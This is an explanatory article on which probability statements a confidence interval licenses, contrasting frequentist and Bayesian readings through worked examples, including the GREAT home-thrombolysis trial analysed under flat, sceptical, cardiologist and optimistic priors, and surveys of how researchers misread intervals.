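# Frequentist and Bayesian readings of a trial result: which probability statements a confidence interval licenses

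## What the numbers in a trial report are probabilities of

A clinical trial compares treatments by randomly assigning patients to them and recording each group's outcomes. A trial report usually gives an estimate of the treatment's effect, a 95% confidence interval and a p-value. The interval and the p-value come from frequentist statistics, in which a probability is the share of times something would happen over many repetitions of the same procedure. In Bayesian statistics, the main alternative, a probability can also express how strongly the available information supports a claim, so "this drug lowers mortality" can have a probability, such as 80%. Frequentist methods do not assign a probability to that claim, because a drug's true effect is the same in every repetition.

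Doctors and patients mostly want a Bayesian probability, and many readers believe that the figures in a trial report provide one. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, clinicians, researchers and statistics teachers understand these figures, with more than 15,000 participants. Misunderstandings were common in every group. People mistook the p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true, and the confidence interval for a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration addressed the Bayesian alternative directly when it announced a draft guidance for industry, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

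### The effect, the estimate and the standard error

Suppose that 1,000 patients receive a new drug and 1,000 receive a placebo, and that 80 die in the drug group and 100 in the placebo group. The true effect is the difference the drug makes among patients like these. It is an unknown constant, equal to the result a trial of unlimited size would give. The estimate is the figure from this one trial, and another 2,000 patients would have given a different one.

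Trial reports often give the effect on an outcome such as death as an odds ratio, which is the odds under treatment divided by the odds under control. The odds of death are the number who die divided by the number who survive. Here they are 80/920, or 0.087, on the drug and 100/900, or 0.111, on placebo, so the odds ratio is 0.78. An odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment when the event is a bad one. For uncommon events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two risks, which here is 8% divided by 10%, or 0.80. Trials that follow patients over time often report a hazard ratio instead, which compares the rates at which events occur in the two groups.

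Statisticians calculate with the natural logarithms of ratios and convert the results back at the end. Halving the odds and doubling them are equally strong effects in opposite directions, but the ratios 0.5 and 2 are not equally far from 1, the value for no effect. Their logarithms, −0.693 and +0.693, are equally far from 0, the logarithm of 1. Estimates from repeated trials also roughly follow a bell-shaped normal distribution on the log scale, provided the trials are not too small.

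The standard error measures how widely the estimate would scatter if the trial ran again and again. For a log odds ratio it is approximately the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four counts:

√(1/80 + 1/920 + 1/100 + 1/900) = 0.157

The two death counts contribute nearly all of this sum, so the precision of such a trial depends far more on the number of events than on the number of patients. The estimate on the log scale is −0.245.

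### The p-value

A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if a stated hypothesis and the statistical model are both true. The hypothesis is usually that the treatment has no effect. In the invented trial, the estimate is 0.245/0.157 = 1.56 standard errors from zero. A normally distributed quantity falls at least that far from its centre, in either direction, 12% of the time, so p = 0.12. This cannot be the probability that the drug has no effect, because the calculation assumes that it has none and considers how the data would vary over imagined repetitions of the trial.

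The assumptions go well beyond "no effect". *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) also lists proper randomisation, harmless patterns of missing data, and an analysis that was not chosen because of its result. A tiny p-value means that the data fit badly with all the assumptions taken together, but it does not identify which of them is wrong.

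Many researchers declare an effect whenever p is 0.05 or less. If they keep to a plan fixed in advance, they will declare one in 5% of trials of treatments that have no effect. Statisticians call this share the type I error rate of the rule, and it depends on the plan. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of a treatment with no effect in which the researcher checked the data 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05. The researcher wrongly declared an effect in 37.6% of these studies.

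### The confidence interval

A normally distributed estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value in 95% of repetitions. Whenever it does, a range extending 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate contains the true value. For the invented trial, that range is −0.245 ± 0.308, or −0.553 to 0.063. Converted back to odds ratios, the 95% confidence interval is 0.58 to 1.06.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman set out the general theory of confidence intervals in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). He treated the true value as a constant and the two limits as varying with the sample. He sought a rule for calculating limits that would enclose the true value with a probability chosen beforehand, whatever that value was. A confidence interval is a range computed by such a rule. Coverage is the share of repeated trials in which the interval contains the true value,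 and it should be 95% for a 95% interval.

The repetitions need not be of the same trial. Neyman imagined a statistician who meets a thousand different problems, applies a valid rule to each, and states each time that the true value lies between the limits. With 99% coverage, about 99% of those statements would be correct. This guarantee is strong because it requires no opinion about which effects are plausible. But it applies to the whole set of statements, and may not hold for a selected subset. Patra and Jha note that if a researcher computes many intervals and reports one only because it excludes zero, that interval no longer has 95% coverage.

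Neyman considered a single interval whose calculated limits were 1 and 2, and asked whether the true value then lies between them with the stated probability. His answer was "obviously in the negative", because the limits are now fixed numbers, as the true value always was, so the true value either lies between them or does not. He compared the true value to the thousandth decimal of π, which he did not know but which no experiment could change. Not everyone has accepted this argument, and *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* (2026) is a recent contribution to the dispute.

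### The interval as a set of unrejected values

Another legitimate way to read a 95% confidence interval is as the range of effect sizes with p-values above 0.05, which concerns the data in hand more directly. One can compute a p-value for any effect size, not only for "no effect". In the invented trial, the estimate lies (0.693 − 0.245)/0.157 = 2.85 standard errors from an odds ratio of 0.5, which gives p = 0.004. For an odds ratio of 0.9, the p-value is 0.37. The odds ratios with p-values above 0.05 run from 0.58 to 1.06, the same range as the confidence interval.

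Neyman built confidence intervals from tests. For each possible true value, he defined an acceptance region, a set of results that would not count against that value. The interval consists of all the values whose acceptance regions contain the observed result, so it contains the true value exactly when the true value's own region contains the result. If that happens in 95% of trials, the interval contains the true value in 95% of trials.

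Some statisticians now prefer the name "compatibility interval". Rafi and Greenland (2019), in *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science*, argue that "confidence" practically invites readers to mistake 95% for the probability that the interval is right. They work through a cohort study (an observational study, with no randomisation) of antidepressant prescriptions in pregnancy and later autism in the child. One analysis gave a hazard ratio of 1.61 with a 95% interval from 0.997 to 2.59. Because the interval just included 1, the study's authors reported no association. Rafi and Greenland recovered the p-values for other hypotheses from the same three numbers:

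| Hypothesis about the hazard | Hazard ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.5 | 0.0000016 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 0.05 |
| Doubled | 2 | 0.37 |
| Tripled | 3 | 0.01 |

A doubling of the hazard fits these data considerably better than no association does. The edge of the interval is also a poor cutoff for accepting or rejecting a value, because values just inside it fit the data almost as badly as values just outside it. Rafi and Greenland calculate that a p-value of 0.05 is barely more surprising than four heads in a row from a fair coin.

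Compatibility is a weak property. Rafi and Greenland observe that any set of data is compatible with having been entirely fabricated, however absurd that suggestion may be for a particular study. The heights on a graph of p-values against effect sizes are p-values, not probabilities of the effects, although the graph looks like a probability distribution, with a peak at the estimate and a tail on each side. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) likewise notes that the range of least surprising hypotheses implies no probability for any of them.

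### Reversing the conditional

The probability of the data given a hypothesis can differ greatly from the probability of the hypothesis given the data. David Spiegelhalter, Keith Abrams and Jonathan Myles illustrate this with a home HIV test in their 2004 textbook on Bayesian approaches to clinical trials. The test is positive for 95% of infected people (its sensitivity) and negative for 98% of uninfected people (its specificity). Among the people who use it, one in 1,000 is infected.

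Among 100,000 users of an HIV test, 100 are infected, and 95 of those test positive. Of the 99,900 who are not infected, 2% test positive, which is 1,998 people. Only 95 of the 2,093 positive results, or 4.5%, therefore come from people with HIV. A person who tests positive has a 95.5% chance of being uninfected, even though an uninfected person has only a 2% chance of testing positive.

The 2% here corresponds to a p-value. A researcher who tested the hypothesis "this person is not infected" at the 5% level would reject it after every positive result, and would usually be wrong. How often the rejection is wrong depends on how common infection is. If one user in ten were infected, a positive result from the same test would mean an 84% chance of infection. The chance of infection can't be calculated from sensitivity and specificity without the prevalence, just as the probability that a drug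 works can't be calculated from a trial's data without a starting probability.

### Bayes's theorem

Bayes's theorem is the general rule for turning the conditional round. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) / P(D)

where P(D) is the overall probability of the data, whether or not H is true. For the HIV test this is 0.95 × 0.001, divided by 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999, which comes to 0.045 as before.

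Bayes' rule works the same way for a trial, where there is a range of possible effects instead of two hypotheses. The prior is a probability distribution for the effect that expresses everything known apart from this trial's data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown effect, so it is higher for effects that would produce such data more often. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each possible effect, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, which is the probability distribution for the effect after taking the trial's data into account. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. These calculations hold the observed data fixed and spread the probability over the possible effects.

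We can count how many people have HIV, but there is usually no such count behind a drug's effect. Neyman objected to the Bayesian solution for this reason. He thought that the quantities statisticians estimate are rarely random, and that even when they are, their distribution is usually unknown. He still called the Bayesian procedure "perfectly justifiable" under Harold Jeffreys's theory of probability, in which a probability can rest on knowledge as well as on frequency. But someone has to choose the prior, and readers with different priors can draw different posteriors from the same trial.

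### Updating with normal distributions

When the prior and the likelihood both have the normal shape, the calculation reduces to a weighted average. Define precision as 1 divided by the variance, where the variance is the square of the standard deviation or standard error. Then:

posterior precision = prior precision + precision of the estimate

posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + precision of the estimate × estimate) / posterior precision

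The Spiegelhalter textbook applies this to a woman's long-term average systolic blood pressure. Two readings average 130 mmHg. Single readings vary around her long-term average with a standard deviation of 5, so the standard error of the mean of two is 5/√2 = 3.54, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 123.1 to 136.9. Blood pressure among women of her age is also well known, and its distribution, assumed to have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, serves as the prior.

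The prior's precision is 1/100 = 0.01 and the readings' precision is 1/12.5 = 0.08, so the posterior precision is 0.09. The posterior mean is (0.01 × 120 + 0.08 × 130)/0.09 = 128.9. The posterior standard deviation is √(1/0.09) = 3.33, and the 95% credible interval runs from 122.4 to 135.4. This interval is slightly narrower than the confidence interval and slightly closer to 120.

The prior receives one ninth of the weight here. In a similar example, the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford's comparison of the two kinds of interval expresses the weight as a sample size. The prior there counts as a quarter of one reading, even if it came from measurements of thousands of women. Those measurements show that women differ a good deal from one another, so they reveal only a little about the woman in the example.

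The posterior also gives probabilities for any threshold. The probability that her average exceeds 135 is 3% under this prior. It would be 8% under a flat prior, which spreads probability evenly over all values on the chosen scale. A flat prior has zero precision, so the formula leaves the estimate and its standard error unchanged, and the 95% credible interval has the same limits as the confidence interval. However, only the credible interval is a probability statement about her blood pressure, and that statement depends on assuming the flat prior.

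With the informative prior, the two intervals also have different error rates. The confidence interval contains the woman's true average for 95% of repeated pairs of readings, whatever that average is. The credible interval contains it 95% of the time on average over women drawn from the prior population. For women with a true average near 120, the credible interval would contain the true value about 96% of the time. For a woman at 150, far out in that population, the figure would be only about 84%, because the prior pulls the result away from her true value. Which guarantee is better depends on whether the woman is a typical draw from that population.

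### Everyday sentences about a trial

The two readings require different wording when reporting a trial result. *Bayesian vs. Frequentist Statements About Treatment Efficacy* (2017), an essay from the biostatistics department at Vanderbilt University, uses a hypothetical blood-pressure trial with p = 0.02 as an example. A frequentist may report evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, but it would be wrong to say that the probability of no difference is 0.02. A Bayesian may report that the drug lowers blood pressure with probability 0.985, but must state the prior along with that probability.

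Some common interpretations of a 95% confidence interval are wrong under both approaches. One is that a repeat of the trial has a 95% chance of producing an estimate inside the first trial's interval. Greenland and colleagues put the chance at 83% for two trials of equal precision, because both estimates have random error. A Bayesian with a flat prior also gets 83%.

The entries below sort the usual statements about the invented trial, which had a confidence interval of 0.58 to 1.06 for the odds ratio and p = 0.12. Every entry assumes that the statistical model is sound. "Halving" means an odds ratio of 0.5 or less.

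| Sentence | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The method used here captures the true effect in 95% of trials." | Follows from the interval alone | This is coverage |
| "The data are compatible with no effect, and also with a 40% cut in the odds of death." | Follows from the interval alone | Odds ratios of 1 and 0.6 both have p above 0.05 |
| "There is a 95% probability that the true odds ratio lies between 0.58 and 1.06." | Needs a prior | This describes a credible interval, whose limits may differ |
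| "The drug probably works." | Needs a prior | This is the posterior probability of an odds ratio below 1 |
| "There is little chance that the drug halves the odds of death." | Needs a prior | A p-value of 0.004 for halving is a probability of data |
| "There is a 12% chance that the drug does nothing." | False on either reading, as a translation of p = 0.12 | The p-value assumes that the drug does nothing |
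| "The trial showed that the drug has no effect." | False on either reading | Sizeable benefits fit the data too |
| "The trial ruled out every effect outside the interval." | False on either reading | Values just outside fit almost as well as values just inside |
| "A repeat of the trial has a 95% chance of an estimate between 0.58 and 1.06." | False on either reading | The repeat has its own random error |

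## The GREAT trial: did treatment at home halve deaths?

Most heart attacks begin when a blood clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart muscle. Thrombolytic drugs dissolve the clot and save more lives the sooner patients receive them. Between 1988 and 1991, general practitioners in the Grampian region of Scotland tested whether giving patients one of these drugs, anistreplase, at home was better than waiting until they reached the hospital.

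The Grampian Region Early Anistreplase Trial (GREAT) enrolled 311 patients whom doctors suspected of having a heart attack. One group received anistreplase at home, and the other received a placebo at home and then anistreplase in hospital, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Grampian Region Early Anistreplase Trial* (2010). GREAT therefore compared earlier with later treatment. The median time from the start of symptoms to receiving the drug was 101 minutes in the home group and 240 minutes in the hospital group, according to a review of six such trials by Morrison, Verbeek and colleagues (2000), *Mortality and Prehospital Thrombolysis for Acute Myocardial Infarction*.

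At the early follow-up, 13 of the 163 patients in the home group had died (8.0%), against 23 of the 148 in the hospital group (15.5%). The odds of death were 13/150 = 0.087 and 23/125 = 0.184, which gives an odds ratio of 0.47. In small trials statisticians often add one half to each of the four counts, which reduces bias and keeps the formulas usable when a count is zero. With that correction:

odds ratio = (13.5/150.5) / (23.5/125.5) = 0.48

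log odds ratio = −0.736

standard error = √(1/13.5 + 1/150.5 + 1/23.5 + 1/125.5) = 0.362

95% confidence interval = −0.736 ± 1.96 × 0.362 = −1.446 to −0.026

As odds ratios, the limits are 0.24 and 0.97. The estimate is 2.03 standard errors from zero, so p = 0.04.

With treatment at home, the estimated odds of death fell by slightly more than half, and the estimated risk fell by slightly less than half, from 15.5% to 8.0% (a ratio of 0.51). The confidence interval runs from a 76% cut in the odds to a 3% cut, so the data are compatible with both a huge benefit and a trivial one. From here on, "halving" means a true odds ratio of 0.5 or less. The probability of halving depends heavily on the prior.

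### A flat prior

With a flat prior on the log odds ratio, the posterior simply takes over the trial's estimate and standard error. An odds ratio of 0.5 has a logarithm of −0.693, which lies slightly above the mean:

(−0.693 + 0.736) / 0.362 = 0.12 standard deviations

A normal distribution has 55% of its probability below that point, so the probability of halving is 0.55. "No effect" lies 2.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of any benefit is 0.98. If "halving" meant halving the risk instead of the odds, the estimated reduction would be just under half, and the probability of halving would drop to slightly below 0.5.

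A flat prior implies strange beliefs about medicine, even though it sounds like an absence of opinion. Suppose it spreads probability evenly, on the log scale, over odds ratios from 0.001 to 1,000. It then gives a 45% probability that the treatment at least halves the odds of death and a 45% probability that it at least doubles them. Only 10% is left for everything in between, where nearly all real treatments for heart attack belong. A prior that is flat on this scale is also not flat on others, such as the scale of the risks themselves.

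The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to flat priors for a related reason in *What’s wrong with Bayes* (2019). His example is an estimate only one standard error above zero, which noise alone would often produce. With a flat prior, the probability that the effect is positive is 84%, and anyone who believed that should be willing to offer odds of 5 to 1 on a positive effect. For GREAT, a trial with 36 deaths and a p-value of 0.04, the corresponding odds on some benefit are about 46 to 1.

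### The cardiologist's prior

In 1992 the statisticians Stuart Pocock and David Spiegelhalter combined GREAT's result with the judgement of a senior cardiologist. The cardiologist's best guess was an odds ratio of about 0.78, with a plausible range of 0.60 to 1.00. On the log scale this range runs from −0.511 to 0, and its midpoint, −0.255, is the prior mean. If we treat the range as holding 95% of the prior probability, the prior standard deviation is 0.511/3.92 = 0.130.

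The weighted average from the blood-pressure example then applies:

prior precision = 1/0.1303² = 58.9

precision of the estimate = 1/0.3623² = 7.6

posterior mean = (58.9 × −0.255 + 7.6 × −0.736) / 66.5 = −0.310

posterior standard deviation = √(1/66.5) = 0.123

The posterior mean corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.73, and the 95% credible interval runs from 0.58 to 0.93. A halving of the odds now lies 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of a reduction at least that large is about 0.001. The probability of some benefit is over 0.99.

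GREAT's result therefore made the cardiologist's view of the treatment slightly more favourable, but halving remained very improbable. Its probability rose from about 1 in 2,600 to about 1 in 1,100. The increase was this small because a result like GREAT's is only about 2.4 times as probable if the true odds ratio is 0.5 as it is if the true odds ratio is 0.78. A reader who starts out thinking halving is very improbable needs much stronger evidence than that to change their mind.

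### A sceptical prior

A sceptical prior expresses doubt about large effects and need not be anyone's actual opinion. *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation* (Spiegelhalter, 2004) describes it as an archetype, with a mean log odds ratio of zero and a spread that sets the degree of doubt. A common choice puts 95% of the probability on odds ratios between 0.5 and 2.0. The standard deviation of the log odds ratio is then 0.693/1.96 = 0.354 and the precision is 8.0, close to that of GREAT.

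The prior mean is zero, so combining the two pulls the estimate about halfway back to no effect:

posterior mean = (7.6 × −0.736) / 15.6 = −0.359

posterior standard deviation = √(1/15.6) = 0.253

The posterior mean corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.70, with a credible interval from 0.43 to 1.15. An odds ratio of 0.5 lies 1.32 standard deviations below the mean on the log scale, so the probability that home treatment at least halves the odds of death is 0.09. The probability that it reduces them at all is 0.92.

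In a lecture, *A Case Study*, the biostatistician Patrick Breheny uses the same sceptical prior for GREAT and an optimistic one. Under the optimistic prior, the most likely effect is a halving of the odds of death, and the chance of harm is 5%. By the same arithmetic, the probability that treatment at least halves the odds rises only slightly under this prior, from 0.50 before the trial to 0.54 after it.

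The four priors lead to these posterior probabilities:

| Claim about the true effect | Flat | Cardiologist | Sceptical | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some benefit (odds ratio below 1) | 0.98 | over 0.99 | 0.92 | over 0.99 |
| Odds cut by 20% or more | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Odds cut by 40% or more | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Odds halved or better | 0.55 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

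All four readers think earlier treatment probably helps, but they disagree about how much. The cardiologist and the optimist were already at least 95% sure of a benefit before seeing the data, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what GREAT contributed than the rise in the sceptic's probability of a benefit from 0.50 to 0.92.

Breheny similarly thinks the trial would mostly convince an optimist or someone with no prior information, give a sceptic some hope, and hardly change the mind of a clinician who already expected a modest benefit. He attributes this to the small number of deaths.

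Adding patients would have resolved the question of halving only slowly. In a trial four times as large with the same proportions of deaths, the probability of halving would be 0.59 with the flat prior, 0.25 with the sceptical one and 0.005 with the cardiologist's. The estimate is almost exactly at the threshold for halving, so even a large trial with this result would not settle which side of the threshold the true effect is on. The estimate is much further from zero, so GREAT is more informative about whether there is a benefit than about whether the benefit amounts to halving.

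### Testing the claim without a prior

A frequentist can also examine the claim that home treatment cut the odds by more than half. The natural test takes the opposing hypothesis that the true odds ratio is exactly 0.5 and calculates how often a trial like GREAT would then produce an estimate of 0.48 or lower. The estimate is 0.12 standard errors below the hypothesised value, so the answer is 45% of the time. The one-sided p-value is 0.45. (It is one-sided because only lower estimates count as evidence for a larger benefit.)

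This p-value of 0.45 is not evidence that the true effect is stronger than halving, nor is it evidence against halving, since an odds ratio of 0.5 fits the data almost perfectly. It also does not mean that the hypothesis has a 45% chance of being true. For comparison, the same one-sided test of "no effect" gives p = 0.02.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has developed a measure, called severity, of how well a test has checked a claim. A claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have produced a result less favourable to it had it been false. The claim that the odds ratio is below 0.5 would be hardest to recognise as false if the true ratio were exactly 0.5. In that case, an estimate higher than GREAT's 0.48 would occur 55% of the time, so the claim has a severity of 0.55.

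That is the same number as the flat-prior posterior probability, because both calculations use the distance between the estimate and the threshold, measured in standard errors on a symmetrical bell curve. The severity calculation holds the true effect fixed and lets the estimate vary around it, while the Bayesian calculation holds the estimate fixed and spreads the probability for the true effect around it. Every number in the flat-prior column of the table above can therefore also be read as a severity.

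A Bayesian who accepts the flat prior concludes from the 0.55 that the treatment slightly more likely than not more than halved the odds of death. On Mayo's reading, 0.55 is a severity, and it is too low to support that claim. If the treatment had exactly halved the odds, the trial would still have produced a result at least this good 45% of the time, so it hardly tested whether the reduction was larger. The claim of some benefit, with a severity of 0.98, has passed a demanding test. These severities are not probabilities that the claims are true, and calculating them doesn't require an opinion about which effects were plausible beforehand.

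The severity and the flat-prior posterior would also differ if the doctors had looked at the deaths after every few dozen patients and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05. A useless treatment would then have had many chances to look good, as in Patra and Jha's simulation, so the severity of "some benefit" would drop below 0.98. The posterior would stay the same. Mayo explains in *I. A principled disagreement* (2021) that error probabilities depend on results that could have occurred but did not, and that a Bayesian who conditions on the data leaves those results out of the calculation. She regards this as a serious problem for using Bayesian methods in trials. A strict Bayesian would reply that the doctors' plans for stopping have no effect on how well anistreplase works, and that two trials with identical data should lead to the same conclusion.

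### How much doubt would undo the result?

The calculations so far start with a prior and end with a conclusion. In 2001 Robert Matthews proposed reversing the process to find how sceptical a reader would have to be for a significant result to stop being convincing.

One reason to question a significant result is that such results are wrong more often than the 5% error rate suggests. In Spiegelhalter's example, 10% of the treatments tested work, trials detect a working treatment 80% of the time, and 5% of trials of useless treatments come out significant. On average, 1,000 trials would produce 80 true discoveries and 45 false ones, so 36% of the discoveries would be false. This calculation requires guessing the share of treatments that work, or estimating it from many past trials, and it treats every significant result alike. Matthews's method instead uses the individual trial's estimate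 and interval.

Take a prior centred on no effect, with standard deviation τ. Write s for the trial's standard error and z for the number of standard errors between its estimate and zero. The 95% credible interval just touches "no effect" when

τ² = s² / ((z/1.96)² − 1)

For GREAT, the published limits of 0.24 and 0.97 have logarithms of −1.427 and −0.030. Working from these rounded figures:

estimate = midpoint = −0.729

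s = 1.397/3.92 = 0.356

z = 0.729/0.356 = 2.045

τ² = 0.127 / (1.089 − 1) = 1.43, so τ = 1.19

The critical prior therefore has a 95% range of ±1.96 × 1.19 = ±2.34 on the log scale, or odds ratios from 0.10 to about 10.

Any prior centred on no effect and narrower than the critical prior leaves "no effect" inside the 95% credible interval. A reader who started out neutral would find GREAT convincing only if they had considered it plausible that giving the drug about two hours earlier could cut the odds of death by 90%, and hardly anyone would. The ordinary sceptical prior, which ranges from 0.5 to 2.0, is far narrower than the critical one, and the credible interval it produced extended past no effect to 1.15.

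The critical value of 0.10 is sensitive to rounding because the interval excludes 1 so narrowly that the formula divides by a number close to zero. With more decimal places in the interval, the critical value becomes 0.07, which leads to the same judgement. If a trial four times as large had produced the same odds ratio, the critical value would be 0.82. To dismiss that trial, a sceptic would have to consider any reduction in the odds of more than 18% implausible, which is hard to defend for a treatment of this kind.

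Matthews's calculation does not apply to the cardiologist, whose prior was centred on a benefit. The cardiologist's credible interval of 0.58 to 0.93 excludes 1, but most of this confidence in a benefit came from the prior, and the trial alone would not persuade a neutral sceptic.

### What later trials added

More data on the same question would be a better check on all these priors. Morrison and colleagues pooled six randomised trials of thrombolysis before arrival at hospital, with 6,434 patients, and found an odds ratio for death in hospital of 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.98. The estimated benefit is much smaller than a halving and close to the cardiologist's guess.

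It is only a partial check. GREAT is one of the six trials, although it carries little weight, and removing it by hand moves the pooled odds ratio to about 0.85, with an interval from 0.71 to about 1. About 85% of the patients came from a single trial, the European Myocardial Infarction Project (EMIP), so this is mostly a comparison between GREAT and EMIP. The outcome also differs, because Morrison and colleagues counted deaths in hospital. GREAT had 11 of these in the home group and 17 in the hospital group, which gives an odds ratio of 0.56, with an interval from 0.25 to 1.23.

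The most interesting difference is how much time the treatments saved. Patients in rural Grampian had a long journey to hospital, and treatment at home gained them a median of 130 minutes. In EMIP the gain was 55 minutes. If treatment saves more lives when given earlier, GREAT should have had the larger effect, and an average over all six trials would understate GREAT's effect.

As a crude adjustment, we can assume that the log odds ratio grows in proportion to the time saved. EMIP's odds ratio of 0.86 for 55 minutes then becomes 0.70 for 130 minutes, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.07. With that as the prior for GREAT, the posterior probability of halving is about 0.10. The second decimal is unreliable, because the proportionality is an assumption and the two trials counted deaths over different periods. Still, a prior built from trial data can give a probability a hundred times the cardiologist's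 and well below the one from a flat prior.

After one year, GREAT's odds ratio was 0.42, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.83, a stronger result than the early one. On those figures, the probability of halving would be about 0.69 with a flat prior and 0.15 with the sceptical prior. After five years, average survival was 208 days longer in the home group. The Myocardial Infarction Triage and Intervention trial, an American trial with paramedics, found no similar benefit. Its one-year odds ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.51 to 2.53. The time saved there was only about half an hour, so this is weak evidence against GREAT, but no comparable trial among the six has confirmed the one-year benefit.

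### Should one opinion outweigh 311 patients?

The cardiologist's prior had a precision of 58.9 and GREAT had a precision of 7.6, so one person's judgement counted almost eight times as much as the trial. Spiegelhalter suggests converting such figures to an equivalent number of events by dividing 4 by the variance, which works for balanced trials with modest effects. By this rule, the cardiologist's prior was equivalent to about 236 deaths and GREAT to about 30. At GREAT's death rate, a trial would need more than 2,000 patients to supply as much information as the cardiologist's prior.

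Objections to this kind of analysis are long-standing, but they have become more urgent since the FDA's draft guidance appeared. *Why results from Bayesian Statistical analyses of clinical trials* (Thoresen, Walløe and Hjort, 2019) warned that results can mislead when a confident prior is combined with a small trial, as in the cardiologist's analysis of GREAT. In *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (Talpos, 2026), Sander Greenland warns that priors let researchers favour the outcome they want.

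Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, proposes safety rules to address this worry and illustrates them with a textbook clinical trial. Under these rules, researchers should justify an informative prior in detail from the research literature, not from a single expert's opinion. The prior should be realistic given actual background data, and experts' agreement that it seems realistic is not enough. Reports should include a reference analysis without the informative prior, so that readers can see how much difference the prior makes. Oke also recommends translating the prior into data and examining the source of those data as critically as the trial itself.

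The cardiologist's prior does badly on some of these rules. Its range of 0.60 to 1.00 sounds modest, and few readers would guess that it is equivalent to evidence from 236 deaths. If that evidence came from earlier trials, the analysts could cite them for others to check, but if it came from clinical intuition, it is hard to see why it should have had so much weight. EMIP's result, published in 1993, fell well inside the cardiologist's range and was about twice as precise. This agreement is reassuring about the prior unless the cardiologist already knew how EMIP was turning out, in which case it would not be an independent check.

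Another of Oke's diagnostics compares the trial's result with what the prior predicts. The cardiologist's prior, combined with the random error of a trial as small as GREAT, predicts an estimated odds ratio between 0.36 and 1.65 with 95% probability. The actual estimate of 0.48 is well inside that range, so the data do not conflict with the prior. But the range is so wide that the trial could hardly have exposed a bad prior. The main difficulty with using strong priors in small trials is that the prior has the most influence when the data are least able to correct it.

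Spiegelhalter agrees that no single prior is correct or should decide the matter. He thinks a Bayesian analysis should show which conclusions follow from which priors. He borrows the term "community of priors", which Robert Kass and Joel Greenhouse coined in 1989, for a set that might include clinicians' opinions, a summary of earlier evidence, a reference prior such as the flat one, and archetypal sceptical and enthusiastic priors. Kass and Greenhouse thought the purpose of a trial was to bring people who initially disagreed to the same conclusion. By that standard, GREAT came fairly close on whether earlier treatment helps at all, but failed on whether it halves deaths, because the probability of halving still ranged from 0.001 to 0.55 depending on the prior.

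A frequentist may doubt that such a range is very useful, since someone still has to decide which priors are reasonable enough to include. Breheny answers that every reader has to weigh a trial against outside evidence somehow. Conventional reports do this in the discussion section, in words he calls vague and possibly flimsy, whereas readers can inspect a stated prior. Oke treats Bayesian analysis as a supplement to the conventional one, and so does Spiegelhalter, despite his enthusiasm for priors. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a prior needs to support it.

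Researchers can at least avoid basing a prior on one person's opinion. Two British trials of an intensive radiotherapy schedule called CHART began in 1990. Before recruitment started, researchers collected eleven opinions about the lung cancer trial and nine about the head-and-neck cancer trial. The clinicians taking part were enthusiastic, but many oncologists who had declined to take part were doubtful, so a prior from either group alone would have misrepresented the profession. The committee that monitored the trials saw Bayesian results at each meeting. Spiegelhalter describes how such a committee can use opposing priors, considering stopping for success only if the data would persuade a sceptic, and for failure only if they would disappoint an enthusiast.

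Regulators have moved in the same direction. In 1994 a senior FDA biostatistician said that he would like to see sceptical priors used more routinely. The 2026 draft guidance asks companies to show that their conclusions hold under different priors. *bayprior* (2026), a paper on tools for documenting priors, points out that the guidance does not prescribe software or diagnostics for this. If a claim needed a posterior probability of 90%, the trial would support some benefit from treatment at home under all four priors in the table, but it would not support a halving of the odds of death under any of them.

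## The lost submarine: can a single computed interval be given its 95%?

GREAT's 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.24 to 0.97. Many readers would conclude, without thinking about a prior, that the true odds ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range. They would reason that the method produces an interval containing the true value in 95% of trials, that GREAT is one such trial, and that nothing about its interval looks unusual. Statisticians have argued since the 1930s about whether this inference is valid, and one of their standard examples is a lost submarine.

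### How common the reading is

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a paper questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at three Dutch universities. A fictitious professor reports a 95% confidence interval for a mean, running from 0.1 to 0.4. Respondents marked six statements about this result as true or false, where "false" meant that the statement does not follow logically from the result. All six were false in the survey's scoring. These are the shares who marked each one true:

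| Statement, in short | First-years | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is above 0 with at least 95% probability | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The mean equals 0 with less than 5% probability | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis of a zero mean is probably wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| The mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| We can be 95% confident that it is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
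| In 95% of repeats the true mean falls between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 79% | 58% |

The researchers accepted 3.45 statements on average, and the first-year students, who had not yet studied statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six. The review by Lytsy and colleagues includes a later Chinese survey of 1,479 people, in which more than 90% accepted at least one false statement about an interval.

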